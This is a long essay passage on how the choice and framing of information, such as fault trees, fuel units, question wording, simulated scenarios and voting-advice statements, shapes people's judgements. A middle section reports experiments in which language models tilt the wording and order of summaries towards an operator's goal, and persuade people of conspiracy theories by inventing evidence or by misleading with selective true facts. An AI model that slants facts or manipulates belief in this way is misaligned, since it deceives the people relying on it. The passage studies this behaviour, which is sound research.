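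In an experiment on professionals, those who knew more estimated probabilities more accurately, but the form of the tree influenced them too. *Effect of knowledge differentiation and state space partitioning on subjective probability estimation* (AlKhars, 2021) describes the experiment, which had 543 valid responses and used a scenario about a "Best Bank Award". The average probability participants gave was 24 percent with a full tree, 36 percent with a pruned one, and about 36 percent with one that merged several branches into one. The experiment varied how much participants knew, which is better evidence than comparing mechanics with students, who differ in many other ways.

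### One outcome shown as two

Fischhoff and colleagues also split branches. For example, they might divide the faults listed under the ignition system between two branches. People thought that a set of faults caused about 30 percent more failures when it appeared as two branches than when it appeared as one. In the earlier congestion charge example, a selector could similarly list the costs to drivers as one row or as separate rows for the charge itself, longer detours and more expensive parking.

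*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers a general explanation. People seem to start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance, then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers depend on how many possibilities are listed. Five studies supported this. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

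An invented example shows how this could affect a preview. Suppose a viewer believes that an economic shock is 20 percent likely, but averages that figure with the probability a shock would have if every scenario on the screen were equally likely. If the preview shows one shock scenario and one normal scenario, the viewer averages 20 and 50 percent and gets 35 percent. If it shows one shock scenario and four versions of normal conditions, both figures are 20 percent, so the estimate stays at 20 percent. In the first section's example, policy A gave the higher average income as long as a shock was less than one-third likely, so this viewer would prefer B on income after seeing two scenarios and A after seeing five.

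A pull towards equal shares cannot fully explain the results of the car experiment, though. The shortened trees had four categories, so an equal share was 25 percent, and the correct figures for "all other problems" were well above that. A pull towards 25 percent would have lowered people's answers, but not below 25 percent, and all three groups gave answers below that. Poor availability probably explains the rest of the drop.

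*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication by Ding and Feldman, is the best recent test of the equal-shares idea. They recruited 603 Americans online and repeated four studies that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003. The original studies changed only the wording of a question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so someone with no information may answer one half. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, so the same person may answer one seventh.

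The wording again changed people's estimates in most of the scenarios, but by less than before. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, an editor's assessment of the replication, Espinosa (2025) counts only one of eleven effects as consistent in size with the original. The results were among the least convincing for the only study in which people made a choice instead of estimating a probability. In 2003, 23 percent of people had picked the riskier of two options under one wording and 11 percent under the other. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for that difference, so a wording that changes people's estimates may not change what they do.

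### Picturing an event

Omitting an outcome makes it seem less likely, and some evidence suggests that imagining one makes it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In results published in 1978, those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. A second experiment found a similar effect for a university football team's coming season.

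Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982 that imagining could affect behaviour as well. They visited householders in Arizona who were about to be offered cable television. They told some about its benefits and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying the same benefits. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47 percent of the second. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference came from thinking a subscription more likely and how much from wanting one more. A selector who presented one option's forecast as a story about the viewer's own street, and a rival's as a row of numbers, could make the first option seem both more likely and more desirable.

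Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a fictitious disease. Those who had to picture vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had not imagined anything. People who tried to list too many causes had the same problem. Asking viewers to imagine a real policy effect that is hard to picture, such as slightly slower growth over 30 years, might also make it seem less likely.

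These results complicate full disclosure. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who explains why each way radioactive waste could escape from a salt mine is improbable. The audience may leave thinking they had no idea so many things could go wrong. People underrate a remote disaster when it is left out and may overrate it when it is described vividly, so a selector cannot be neutral merely by adding scenarios. Printing an estimated probability beside each scenario would at least give viewers a figure to check their impressions against.

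### The unit of measurement

The clearest experiments on metrics are about fuel. Americans usually measure a car's efficiency in miles per gallon, but the fuel it burns is the distance driven divided by that number. Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 500 gallons, and going from 40 to 50 saves 50.

In 2008 Richard Larrick and Jack Soll asked 77 students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel each would save. Sixty percent ranked them by the increase in miles per gallon, and 1 percent ranked them correctly. On average, the students rated a change from 34 to 50 miles per gallon as the most beneficial, although a change from 18 to 28 saves more than twice as much fuel.

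Larrick and Soll then asked 171 American adults to choose a plan for a town that wanted to cut its fuel use. The town could replace 100 cars that did 15 miles per gallon with ones that did 19, or replace 100 cars that did 34 with ones that did 44. If each car travels 10,000 miles a year, the first plan saves about 14,000 gallons a year and the second about 6,700. Twenty-five percent of people who saw only miles per gallon chose the plan that saved more, compared with 64 percent of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles. Gamliel (2015) found a related error when people had to combine city and motorway figures. About 70 percent chose the less efficient of two cars, and fewer did when the figures were in gallons per mile.

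Like the unit used for fuel, the period of time used to state a risk can affect people's judgements. In Slovic and colleagues' figures, a single car trip had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of killing someone, which makes a seat belt seem hardly worth the trouble. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, the risk of death was about 1 percent and the risk of at least one disabling injury was 33 percent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable towards seat belts than people who considered a single trip.

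The unit used in a question can change the answer. People asked how many of every 100,000 flu patients die gave an average estimate of 393. Others were told that 80 million Americans catch flu in a normal year and were asked to estimate the total number of deaths. Their average was 4,800, which is 6 in every 100,000. The true rate was about 1 in every 100,000. A survey of what the public learned from a preview could therefore give very different results depending on the form of its questions.

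There is less evidence that units affect what people buy. According to Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency*, US fuel labels now include fuel used per mile, though less prominently than miles per gallon. E2e's *Current Projects* describes a field experiment that the economists Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel designed to test whether the illusion misleads real car buyers. In 2019 they reported that giving new-car shoppers fuel-cost information had no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. They tested fuel-cost information in general, so the result doesn't disprove the illusion. Buyers may understand the figures better and still care more about size or price.

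### Same fact or different facts

Researchers distinguish equivalence framing from emphasis framing. Equivalence framing presents one fact in different ways, such as miles per gallon or gallons per mile, and readers can work out each version from the other. Emphasis framing draws attention to different true facts, and knowing one doesn't reveal the others.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on equivalence in 1981. They described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 people chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was preferred by 72 percent. A second group of 155 people saw the same options described in terms of deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die. Only 22 percent chose it.

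This result has held up better than many from its time. A large replication project with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples found a clear effect, though only about half as large as the original. Researchers disagree about what the effect means. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the two wordings are not equivalent, and people who respond differently to them may not be making a mistake.

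Evidence on emphasis is harder to interpret, because people who receive different facts can reasonably reach different conclusions. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two leaflets from the manufacturer of an oral contraceptive, one for doctors and one for patients. Readers did not know what the drug was. Those who saw the patients' leaflet thought that users were 5.1 times as likely as non-users to die of blood clots, while those who saw the doctors' leaflet thought they were 2.5 times as likely. But the first group also put the overall death rate at 1 in 40,000, while the second put it at 1 in 2,000. The patients' leaflet made the drug look more dangerous by one measure and much safer by the other, so a researcher who asked only one of the two questions would have missed one of these effects.

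Emphasis can also affect how people weigh their values. In 1997 Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan speak, and the researchers traced the difference mainly to how important students considered public order. Both groups had much the same values to draw on, but the reports made different ones seem relevant. Later experiments tested what happens when people hear competing frames.

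Choosing which scenarios to show is a form of emphasis framing. A viewer who knows how a policy performs in a boom cannot work out how it performs in a shock unless someone runs the shock scenario. Choosing between "one household in five loses" and "four in five do not lose" is equivalence framing, which also causes trouble in the online tools that match voters with parties. A viewer can undo the effect of a unit or a wording with a calculator, or the preview can print both versions.

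It also means the most rigorous evidence is about the less important problem for previews. Experiments on equivalence are convincing because they change only the wording, so a change in people's choices is hard to explain as learning. The fault-tree studies come closer to scenario selection because they remove content. They still have a standard for what people should have answered, but only because the question was about frequency. No such standard exists for how much a viewer should have cared about low-income drivers before a preview left them out.

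### From car repairs to lasting values

People have no deep commitments about why cars fail to start, which probably makes the effects larger than they would be for a policy that people already have views on. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that people spread money across whatever groups they saw, so regrouping the beneficiaries changed how much each received. The effect was weaker among people with strong preferences. A similar experiment with bowls of sweets failed to replicate in one 2017 study but replicated in another in 2024. If strong preferences protect people from this effect, previews would have most influence on questions that are new to the public, which are often the ones governments most want to simulate.

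In the fuel experiments, Larrick and Soll also told people that the goal was to save fuel, so one plan was better and a better unit helped people find it. Value choices don't come with a set goal, so nobody can say in the same way whether average income or the share of households worse off is the right metric for a tax reform. An experiment might show that changing the metric changes people's votes, but it could not show which group had made a mistake.

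Most of these studies also measured answers within minutes. Slovic and colleagues said it was still unclear whether the more favourable attitudes in their seat-belt study would last or lead anyone to buckle up. The cable television study did track whether people later subscribed, but subscribing is very different from changing one's values. To detect a change in values, researchers could ask people how many more households they would allow to lose out in exchange for a given rise in average income, then show each group a different accurate preview of one reform. Several months later, they could ask the same people about a reform that none of the previews had covered. It would be hard to attribute a difference between the groups at that point to the wording of a chart they had seen months before.

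## Experiments with AI systems that select and frame facts

In the fault-tree and fuel experiments, researchers chose by hand what each group would see. Language models now do much of this selection. They write the summaries that appear in search results, and Onelink-Community's software turns simulated residents' reactions into a report for officials. Since 2025, several research teams have tested how models handle facts when the people running them want a particular outcome, and how AI-written text affects its readers.

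### What changes when a model has a goal

Suppose an insurer has a language model summarise a health insurance plan for a family deciding whether to join. The model has six true facts, three that favour joining and three that count against it. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how such a summary changes when the model also knows that the insurer wants more families to enrol.

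JANUS has 160 scenarios of this kind, 20 in each of eight fields, including finance, healthcare, law and public policy. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960 and rewrote the unsuitable ones. The facts are invented, but the models have to treat them as true.

Each model summarises every scenario twice, with the same description of the recipient, the same six facts in the same shuffled order and the same task. The only difference is the system message, which contains an operator's background instructions. The neutral version asks for a concise summary that uses only the facts provided. The other version gives the model a role, such as enrolment specialist, and names the institution's goal, such as higher enrolment, but doesn't tell the model to mislead anyone. The researchers compare the two summaries on five measures, so a model that is always upbeat is penalised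 only if the goal makes it more upbeat.

The researchers tested 12 configurations of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, running some models both with and without a reasoning mode. The table shows the average change that a goal produced, converted from the scores for each configuration.

| Measure | What it compares | Average change with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable and adverse facts included | Gap moved 0.6 percentage points towards favourable facts |
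| Emphasis | Share of the text about favourable facts | Up about 3 percentage points |
| Ordering | Which comes first in each pair of a favourable and an adverse fact | Favourable fact first in about 11 percentage points more pairs |
| Specificity | Share of the original numbers kept | Down about 1.6 percentage points |
| Framing | Whether the wording makes the goal look more or less attractive | About one mention in five moved a step in the goal's favour |

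The goals barely affected which facts the models included. Models kept 99.6 percent of the adverse facts under neutral instructions and 98.5 percent with a goal. But the number of summaries that left out at least one fact more than doubled, from 62 to 137 out of 1,920.

Order and wording changed much more. Three favourable and three adverse facts form nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, and a system with a goal put the favourable fact first in about one more of those pairs. The wording shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations. In the insurance example, the neutral summary gave the most the family could pay in a year as $8,900 and included a warning that costs would be hard to predict. The summary written with a goal called the amount "just $8,900". The plan covered care outside the insurer's network only in emergencies, and this summary presented that limit as a safety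 net. Someone who checked it against the list would still find all six facts.

The two GPT-5.4 models shifted least, and DeepSeek v4 in reasoning mode shifted most. Neither size nor reasoning reliably made a model more neutral. The shifts were largest in media, workplace and finance scenarios, smaller in public policy, and close to zero in law for most models. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that models associate legal writing with caution and writing in the first three fields with persuasion.

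It is less certain that the shifts would mislead anyone. Two annotators judged the 25 pairs of summaries with the largest shifts and the 25 with the smallest, without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. The goal-driven summary was judged to give a rosier impression than the facts justified in 56 percent of judgments on the large-shift pairs and 14 percent on the small-shift pairs. Even for the largest shifts, the annotators often saw no problem or thought the neutral summary was the rosier one.

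The main limitation of JANUS is that the researchers supplied the facts, so it doesn't test which futures a model would think of. The models also had little reason to leave any facts out, because six short facts fit easily into a summary, whereas a selector who has run 500 simulations has to leave out nearly everything. Of the seven choices that shape a preview, JANUS mainly tests the last, which is the wording and order of results.

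### Arguments that survive repeated rewriting

A preview may go through several models before the public sees it. One might summarise the simulation, a second might turn the summary into a report, and a third might shorten the report for a website. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested an extreme version of this process by having Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on a text 100 times. Each time, the model received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

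In one experiment, the text contained four arguments about a policy, one strong and one weak on each side. The policy was either to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes or to let a controversial speaker appear at a university. The researchers called an argument strong if it comes to mind easily and seems relevant, such as the cost of housing. The weak arguments, such as lower vehicle emissions, may be just as valid but take more steps to explain.

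After 100 rounds, the texts retained 25 percent of the key ideas in the strong arguments and 14 percent of those in the weak ones. Retention was about equal for arguments for and against the policies, at 19 and 20 percent. When the researchers sent each argument through on its own, strong arguments lost most of their advantage. The emissions argument, for example, kept 34 percent of its ideas alone but 14 percent alongside the other three.

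The texts had lost most of the arguments that readers were least likely to think of themselves. A check for political bias would find little, because both sides lost about the same amount. Russo and Kolzow found that people underestimate causes that don't come to mind easily, so a model that drops such points removes the ones readers most need to see. The labels "strong" and "weak" are somewhat uncertain, because they rest partly on 2007 research by Dennis Chong and James Druckman and partly on the expectations of this study's researchers, who checked them with a language model.

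Ghafouri and Ferrara also examined how well expressions of uncertainty survive. In a news story about library renovations, place names lasted all 100 rounds, but half of the hedged phrases were gone after about one round. In another experiment, ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ten ended up sounding moderately confident. If a preview went through the same process, a weak forecast and a well-supported one could sound equally reliable.

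Real reports don't go through 100 rewrites, but some of these changes appear after only one. The researchers had the model relay social media posts about a career change. Of the posts that began as anxious, 96 percent still read as anxious after 100 rounds. When the researchers then asked the model to share the message with a human reader, the figure fell to 27 percent, and more than half of the posts read as hopeful. If models treat writing about policy the same way, a warning about job losses could become encouraging when a model passes it to the public, even if nobody wanted it to. All of these results come from one model, and others may filter differently.

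### When a model thinks up the consequences

The futures wheel is a brainstorming method. Participants write a new technology or event in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next, then ask the same question about each answer. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models do this for four uses of AI:

- a chatbot companion
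- a soft toy that answers children's science questions
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- a hypothetical app that matches people who want an assisted death with providers.

Unlike in JANUS, the models had to come up with the consequences themselves. In a pilot, more than 90 percent of the consequences in the final round were risks. The researchers wanted a better balance, so they ran six copies of the model and gave each a different attitude: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The pessimistic copies produced mostly risks, and the optimistic ones produced more benefits.

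Choosing which copies of a model generate the list gives a selector much more influence than the method in JANUS, where a goal changed how a fixed list was presented. A selector who used only enthusiastic copies could get a list tilted towards benefits without deleting any risks, and could truthfully say that the public was seeing everything the model had produced.

Some gaps remained whatever the attitude. In all three models the researchers compared, most consequences were social and almost none were environmental. Rerunning the wheel did little to help. Over 30 runs of the main model, GPT-4.1 mini, the mix of topics hardly changed, and the number of new risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs. A selector could therefore run a model dozens of times, find that it had stopped producing new ideas, and wrongly conclude that the list was complete.

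Seven specialists reviewed the lists of risks for the toy, the griefbot and the app. They considered the lists broad, and some said they saw risks there that they had never thought of. But they added 19 more, including electronic waste from discarded toys. One specialist asked whether anyone would find out if a child told the toy about being abused.

People working without AI also missed some kinds of risk. Experts listed 7 to 17 risks for each use of AI and laypeople 14 to 20, none of them political or economic. Their risks were closer to personal experience, and evaluators thought them more likely to happen than the models' risks. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using AI to widen the list and people to judge and add to it. That seems sensible for previews too, although the topics a model misses may depend on the subject. A model listing the effects of a congestion charge would probably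 mention air pollution.

### Search summaries about benefits or harms

Evidence about readers comes from separate experiments. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. The researchers registered their main hypotheses beforehand.

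The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people's answers compared with no summary, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary).

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. But whoever chooses between the two summaries controls the full difference between their effects, which for attitudes is about half a standard deviation.

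Only the summary of harms had a clear effect on policy support. But when Xu and colleagues directly compared the effects of the harms and benefits summaries, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), so the experiment doesn't establish that harms persuade people more than benefits do. Summaries of benefits may have a smaller effect that the experiment could not detect.

Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but the difference was small, and position had no detectable effect on intended behaviour or policy support. The benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue. This fits the earlier evidence that people with settled preferences are harder to persuade. The harm summaries showed no such pattern for attitudes.

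This was an experiment on emphasis framing, so it measures how much influence a selector would have but leaves open whether readers went wrong.

### A chatbot that takes a side on defence spending

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a choice closer to the ones governments put to the public. Americans rated their preferred level of defence spending from 1 (cut it substantially) to 8 (increase it substantially), before and after talking with one of three chatbots. One chatbot argued for a decrease, one argued for an increase and one stayed neutral. The researchers analysed responses from 336 people, after excluding 178 who had technical problems or didn't finish.

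On average, people who talked to the decrease chatbot lowered their answer by 0.44 points, those who talked to the neutral chatbot lowered theirs by 0.25, and those who talked to the increase chatbot raised theirs by 0.18. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the increase chatbot raised answers by 0.43 points, which was statistically significant. The decrease chatbot lowered them by only 0.19 points, which could easily be chance.

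The researchers say that the three chatbots used the same accurate facts and differed only in how they appealed to people's values. But the instructions told the chatbots arguing for a decrease and for an increase to "persuasively convince" the user, and told both to appeal to fiscal conservatism. So the experiment can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of telling a chatbot to persuade. It is stronger evidence that one conversation can change someone's budget preference than that framing alone can.

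Wise and colleagues also report a possible backfire effect, in which people who disagreed with a chatbot's values moved further away from its position. Their figures give this little support. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the decrease chatbot, 12 favoured an increase, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. Liberals seem to have been open to arguments from the other side, since 37 percent favoured an increase after talking to the increase chatbot, compared with 13 percent after the neutral one. A strong backfire effect would limit what a biased selector of previews could achieve.

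### Misleading people with mostly true statements

A model instructed to be truthful can still mislead people through the facts it chooses. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

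When GPT-4o had permission to lie, its arguments for a theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points on average. In a new experiment with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and the increase fell to 4.55 points. The instruction had little effect on its arguments against the theories, which lowered belief by about 11 points with the instruction and 13 without it.

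The average of 4.55 combines two very different kinds of conversation. In about 15 percent of cases, the model didn't promote the theory as instructed, and belief fell by about 14 points. In these conversations, it often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it argued for the theory and was still 64 percent as effective as when it could lie. These figures imply that belief rose by nearly 8 points when the truthful model argued for the theory.

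The automated fact-checker still rated 6 percent of the model's claims as false, down from 23 percent when the model could lie, so false claims may explain part of the remaining effect. They probably don't explain all of it, because belief still rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. It could choose suggestive facts, leave out their context or put two true claims side by side so that they seemed connected. For example, it could truthfully say that a government once ran a secret programme and that the same government now denies running another. The researchers did not vary these techniques separately, so it is unclear which accounted for most of the effect.

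The final experiment used four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists an operator who wants to mislead people.

The same protection would be harder to get for a preview. The instruction to be truthful worked mainly because most of the theories were false and so were hard to argue for with facts. Accurate facts support both sides of a choice between higher average income and fewer households made worse off. A model could argue for either policy while fully following the instruction, so the instruction would do little to limit a selector's power.

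### Whether people notice

People noticed the missing material in some experiments but not in others. Ghafouri and Ferrara had about 200 people read either the original text about the controversial speaker or a version that had been rewritten 100 times. Readers rated on a seven-point scale how fairly the text presented both sides. The original scored 6.5 and the rewritten version scored 4.5, even though readers of the rewritten version had never seen the original.

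The rewritten text also seems to have changed what readers cared about. They rated safety as more important, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.0. They were about as willing to let the speaker appear, but less confident in their view. The safety rating is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring a change in values, but of the four considerations the researchers asked about, only safety changed significantly.

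A different group read the texts about sweeteners and found the rewritten versions more credible and trustworthy. They also thought the rewritten versions' level of confidence was more appropriate, whether the original had been too tentative or too certain. Readers may notice when a text on a controversy omits one side, but they have no obvious way to tell that caveats have been removed from a forecast.

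In conversation, people were even less likely to notice bias. When the models in the conspiracy study had permission to lie, participants rated those that promoted a theory as no more biased than those that argued against it. They also found the promoting models less adversarial and said these models gave them more new information and better arguments. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting models may have seemed less adversarial because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so a model that argued for one was agreeing with them.

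Noticing an AI's bias may not help people much. Wise and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and others in which politically biased chatbots changed people's opinions and budget choices, and recognising the bias gave people little protection. General trust in AI seems to matter more. In the conspiracy study, people who trusted AI moved further in whichever direction the model argued, while those who used it often moved less. In the search experiment, the summaries also generally had more effect on people who trusted AI more.

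### How large the effects are and how long they last

The effects are hard to compare across experiments. The conspiracy study included only people who were unsure, so their starting answers were close together and a given shift in points equals more standard deviations. This makes the truthful model's effect of 4.55 points, or 0.38 standard deviations, look larger next to the quarter of a standard deviation in the search experiment.

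A shift of this size could still matter in a vote. If a summary of harms lowered every voter's support by 0.23 standard deviations, as it lowered policy support in the search experiment, a proposal that had split voters evenly would lose by about 59 to 41. This assumes that support follows a bell curve, that every voter sees the same summary and nothing that offsets it, and that the effect lasts until polling day.

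It is unclear whether the effects of a truthful preview would last. In the defence and conspiracy studies, researchers asked people for their views again straight after the conversation. Wise and colleagues cite a larger 2025 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and others, in which some effects of AI persuasion lasted for weeks. The most persuasive models in that experiment could also be less accurate, so it may overstate how long a truthful preview's effects would last.

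Corrections can undo at least some of the change. After GPT-4o, which had been allowed to lie, promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief in the theory fell to about 3 points below where it had started. An accurate but selective preview contains no false claims to rebut, so to correct it, someone would have to identify the missing scenarios and supply them.

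Changing someone's belief doesn't always change what they do in public. In the last conspiracy experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models made people believe the theory considerably more, but had little effect on their willingness to post in its favour. Arguments against the theories had a much larger effect on posting. Voting in a secret ballot doesn't risk a person's reputation the way posting does, so the same caution might not limit AI's influence on a referendum.

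### What this implies for simulated futures

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see different simulated futures before they made a choice about values, so we have to infer the likely effect of a selective preview from studies of its parts. The futures wheel study found that models overlook whole categories of consequences, and JANUS found that they adjust order and wording to suit a goal. The search experiment found that people respond to which side of an issue they see. These studies covered different subjects, so we can't simply add their effects together.

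The conversation studies may exaggerate what a preview would do, because a chatbot can respond to each objection and a chart of incomes in 2040 can't. But the experiments may also understate the effect, because participants had access to other sources. People who read a search summary could still see the other results on the page, and anyone can look up a rebuttal to a well-known conspiracy theory. A new policy may have only one official simulation, with nothing to compare it to.

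The biggest gap is between opinions and values. In the earlier invented example, policy A does better in a boom and policy B in a shock. If researchers showed one group the boom and steady scenarios and another the steady and shock scenarios, the second group would probably choose B more often. That could be because they thought a shock was more likely, or because they had become less willing to let some households lose out in exchange for higher average income. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking everyone for both judgments as well as their choice. If the groups differed only in how likely they thought a shock was, showing everyone the same credible estimate of the risk might remove the difference in their choices. If they differed in how willing they were to accept the trade-off, the selector would have influenced what people want, and a better forecast would not reverse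 that.

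## Voting advice tools: how the choice of questions changes the answer

Voting advice applications are online questionnaires that tell people which party or candidate shares their views. A typical one shows about 30 statements, such as "High pensions should be taxed more", and asks the user to agree or disagree with each. The software compares the answers with the parties' positions and ranks the parties by how closely they match. The builders of these tools select what people consider before a choice, as the builders of consequence previews do, although the tools don't forecast anything. Researchers have measured the effects of that selection much more thoroughly for voting advice tools than for simulated futures.

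Many voters use voting advice tools. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 15 democracies in which use since 2020 ranged from 20 percent of voters in Switzerland to 68 percent in Finland. Media outlets and public institutions run most of the tools and try to be impartial.

The selection matters because each statement adds to the score. Suppose a voter agrees with one party about welfare and with another about crime. A questionnaire with ten statements on welfare and five on crime will recommend the first party, and one with the numbers reversed will recommend the second. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) report in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* that builders usually look for statements that are politically important, cover many issues and divide the parties, and that some builders let parties veto a statement.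 Builders don't systematically check which parties the final list will favour.

### Half a million versions of one questionnaire

Walgrave helped build Doe De Stemtest, a tool the public broadcaster VRT offered to Dutch-speaking Belgians before the 2007 general election. Political scientists from four universities drew up a shortlist of 50 statements, balanced by issue and political direction, and the parties accepted it. A polling firm then asked a random sample of 1,000 people about all 50.

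The final tool needed only 36 of the 50 statements, which can be chosen in about 937 billion ways. Walgrave and colleagues drew 500,000 of these sets at random. For each set, they matched all 1,000 people with parties and counted how often each party came first. The table compares the results with the election.

| Party or alliance | Average share of advice | Standard deviation | Share of 2007 vote |
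|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 39.2% | 7.2 points | 16.3% |
| Christian Democrats | 16.0% | 4.1 points | 29.6% |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 points | 19.0% |
| Liberals | 6.8% | 3.9 points | 18.8% |
| Greens | 3.8% | 2.5 points | 6.3% |

Most sets gave fairly similar advice. About two thirds recommended the Christian Democrats to between 12 and 20 percent of people. But the least favourable set recommended that party to 5 percent, and the most favourable to 32 percent. The Liberals' share ranged from 0.3 to 23 percent, and Vlaams Belang's from 4 to 26 percent.

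The standard deviations show that a party can easily gain or lose four points by chance, even when builders choose statements without looking at the outcome. Someone with the survey data could deliberately search for a more extreme set, such as one that gives the Christian Democrats 32 percent. Such a set would turn up by chance only about once in 20,000 draws, but every statement in it would come from a list the parties had approved. A targeted search could probably find even more extreme sets, since the random search covered only about one in every 1.9 million possible sets.

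The simulation can also provide evidence that a selector did not favor any party. The 36 statements the broadcaster actually used gave every party a share close to its average.

An average result isn't necessarily neutral. The Socialists received 39 percent of the advice but 16 percent of the vote. The shortlist of 50 statements may have favoured them, or their policies may have been more popular than the party. The simulation can't distinguish these explanations, because every set came from that shortlist. Two random sets share about 26 statements on average, so the simulation probably understates how much the advice depends on the selection of statements as a whole. Walgrave and colleagues acknowledge that another shortlist might have favoured different parties.

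They also ran a more realistic version, in which a statement counted for more if a party's manifesto gave its issue more attention. The average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points, but most of the increase came from the Liberals, whose figure more than doubled.

### Deliberate selection

Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, deliberately searched for sets of questions that favoured a chosen party. They used voters' and candidates' answers to the 75 questions in Smartvote, Switzerland's main voting advice tool. Keeping only the questions that helped a party most increased how often the tool recommended that party by as much as 261 percent. They also point out that a designer can double a question's weight by asking it again in the negative.

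Berdoz and colleagues rate manipulation through the choice of questions as unlikely but high in impact. A designer would need data on people's answers to find the best set of questions. Simulated citizens might make this easier by supplying rough answers before any real voter had seen the questions.

Some of the people who choose the questions have an obvious interest in the result. Kristensen, writing for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, reported that parties in Denmark and Sweden had built their own voting tests for the European elections. Critics said the tests could mislead voters, and one of the tests ranked among the top results on Google.

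### Disagreement between impartial tools

Before the 2006 Dutch election, two established tools gave very different advice to the same sample of people. Stemwijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28 percent of them, and Kieskompas recommended it to 12 percent. For the Christian Democrats, the figures were 13 and 21 percent. Only 43 percent of the people who used both tools received the same recommendation. Walgrave and colleagues, who report this comparison by Jan Kleinnijenhuis and André Krouwel, consider the choice of statements the most likely cause. But voting tools also differ in how they establish parties' positions and calculate matches, so the comparison can't show how much the statements contributed.

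If tools disagree, it would help to have an independent standard for matching voters with parties. Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, used the standard that voters should match the party closest to them on the left-right scale. They found that adding left-right statements to the Belgian tool matched more left-wing voters with left-wing parties and more right-wing voters with right-wing ones. The added statements also gave an advantage to parties with more extreme positions. A builder who removed those statements to help moderate parties would make the tool worse at matching people on the left-right scale.

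### Wording and scoring

The wording of the tools' statements can also influence what people say they want. In a survey from the 1940s, 54 percent of respondents said public speeches against democracy should be forbidden, but when others were asked whether such speeches should be allowed, 75 percent said no. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016) tested whether such differences occur in a real voting tool in *Positive vs. Negative*. Before the 2014 city election in Utrecht, they randomly varied the wording of 16 of the 30 statements in a version of Kieskompas. For example, some users read that the city should allow the most polluting cars in its centre, and others read that it should ban them.

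In an experiment with 31,112 participants, people were more reluctant to agree with a negative statement than to disagree with its positive counterpart. As a result, when a statement proposed banning certain cars, their answers made them look more favourable to those cars. The effect appeared mainly among people with less education and less interest in politics, who are also an important audience for voting advice tools.

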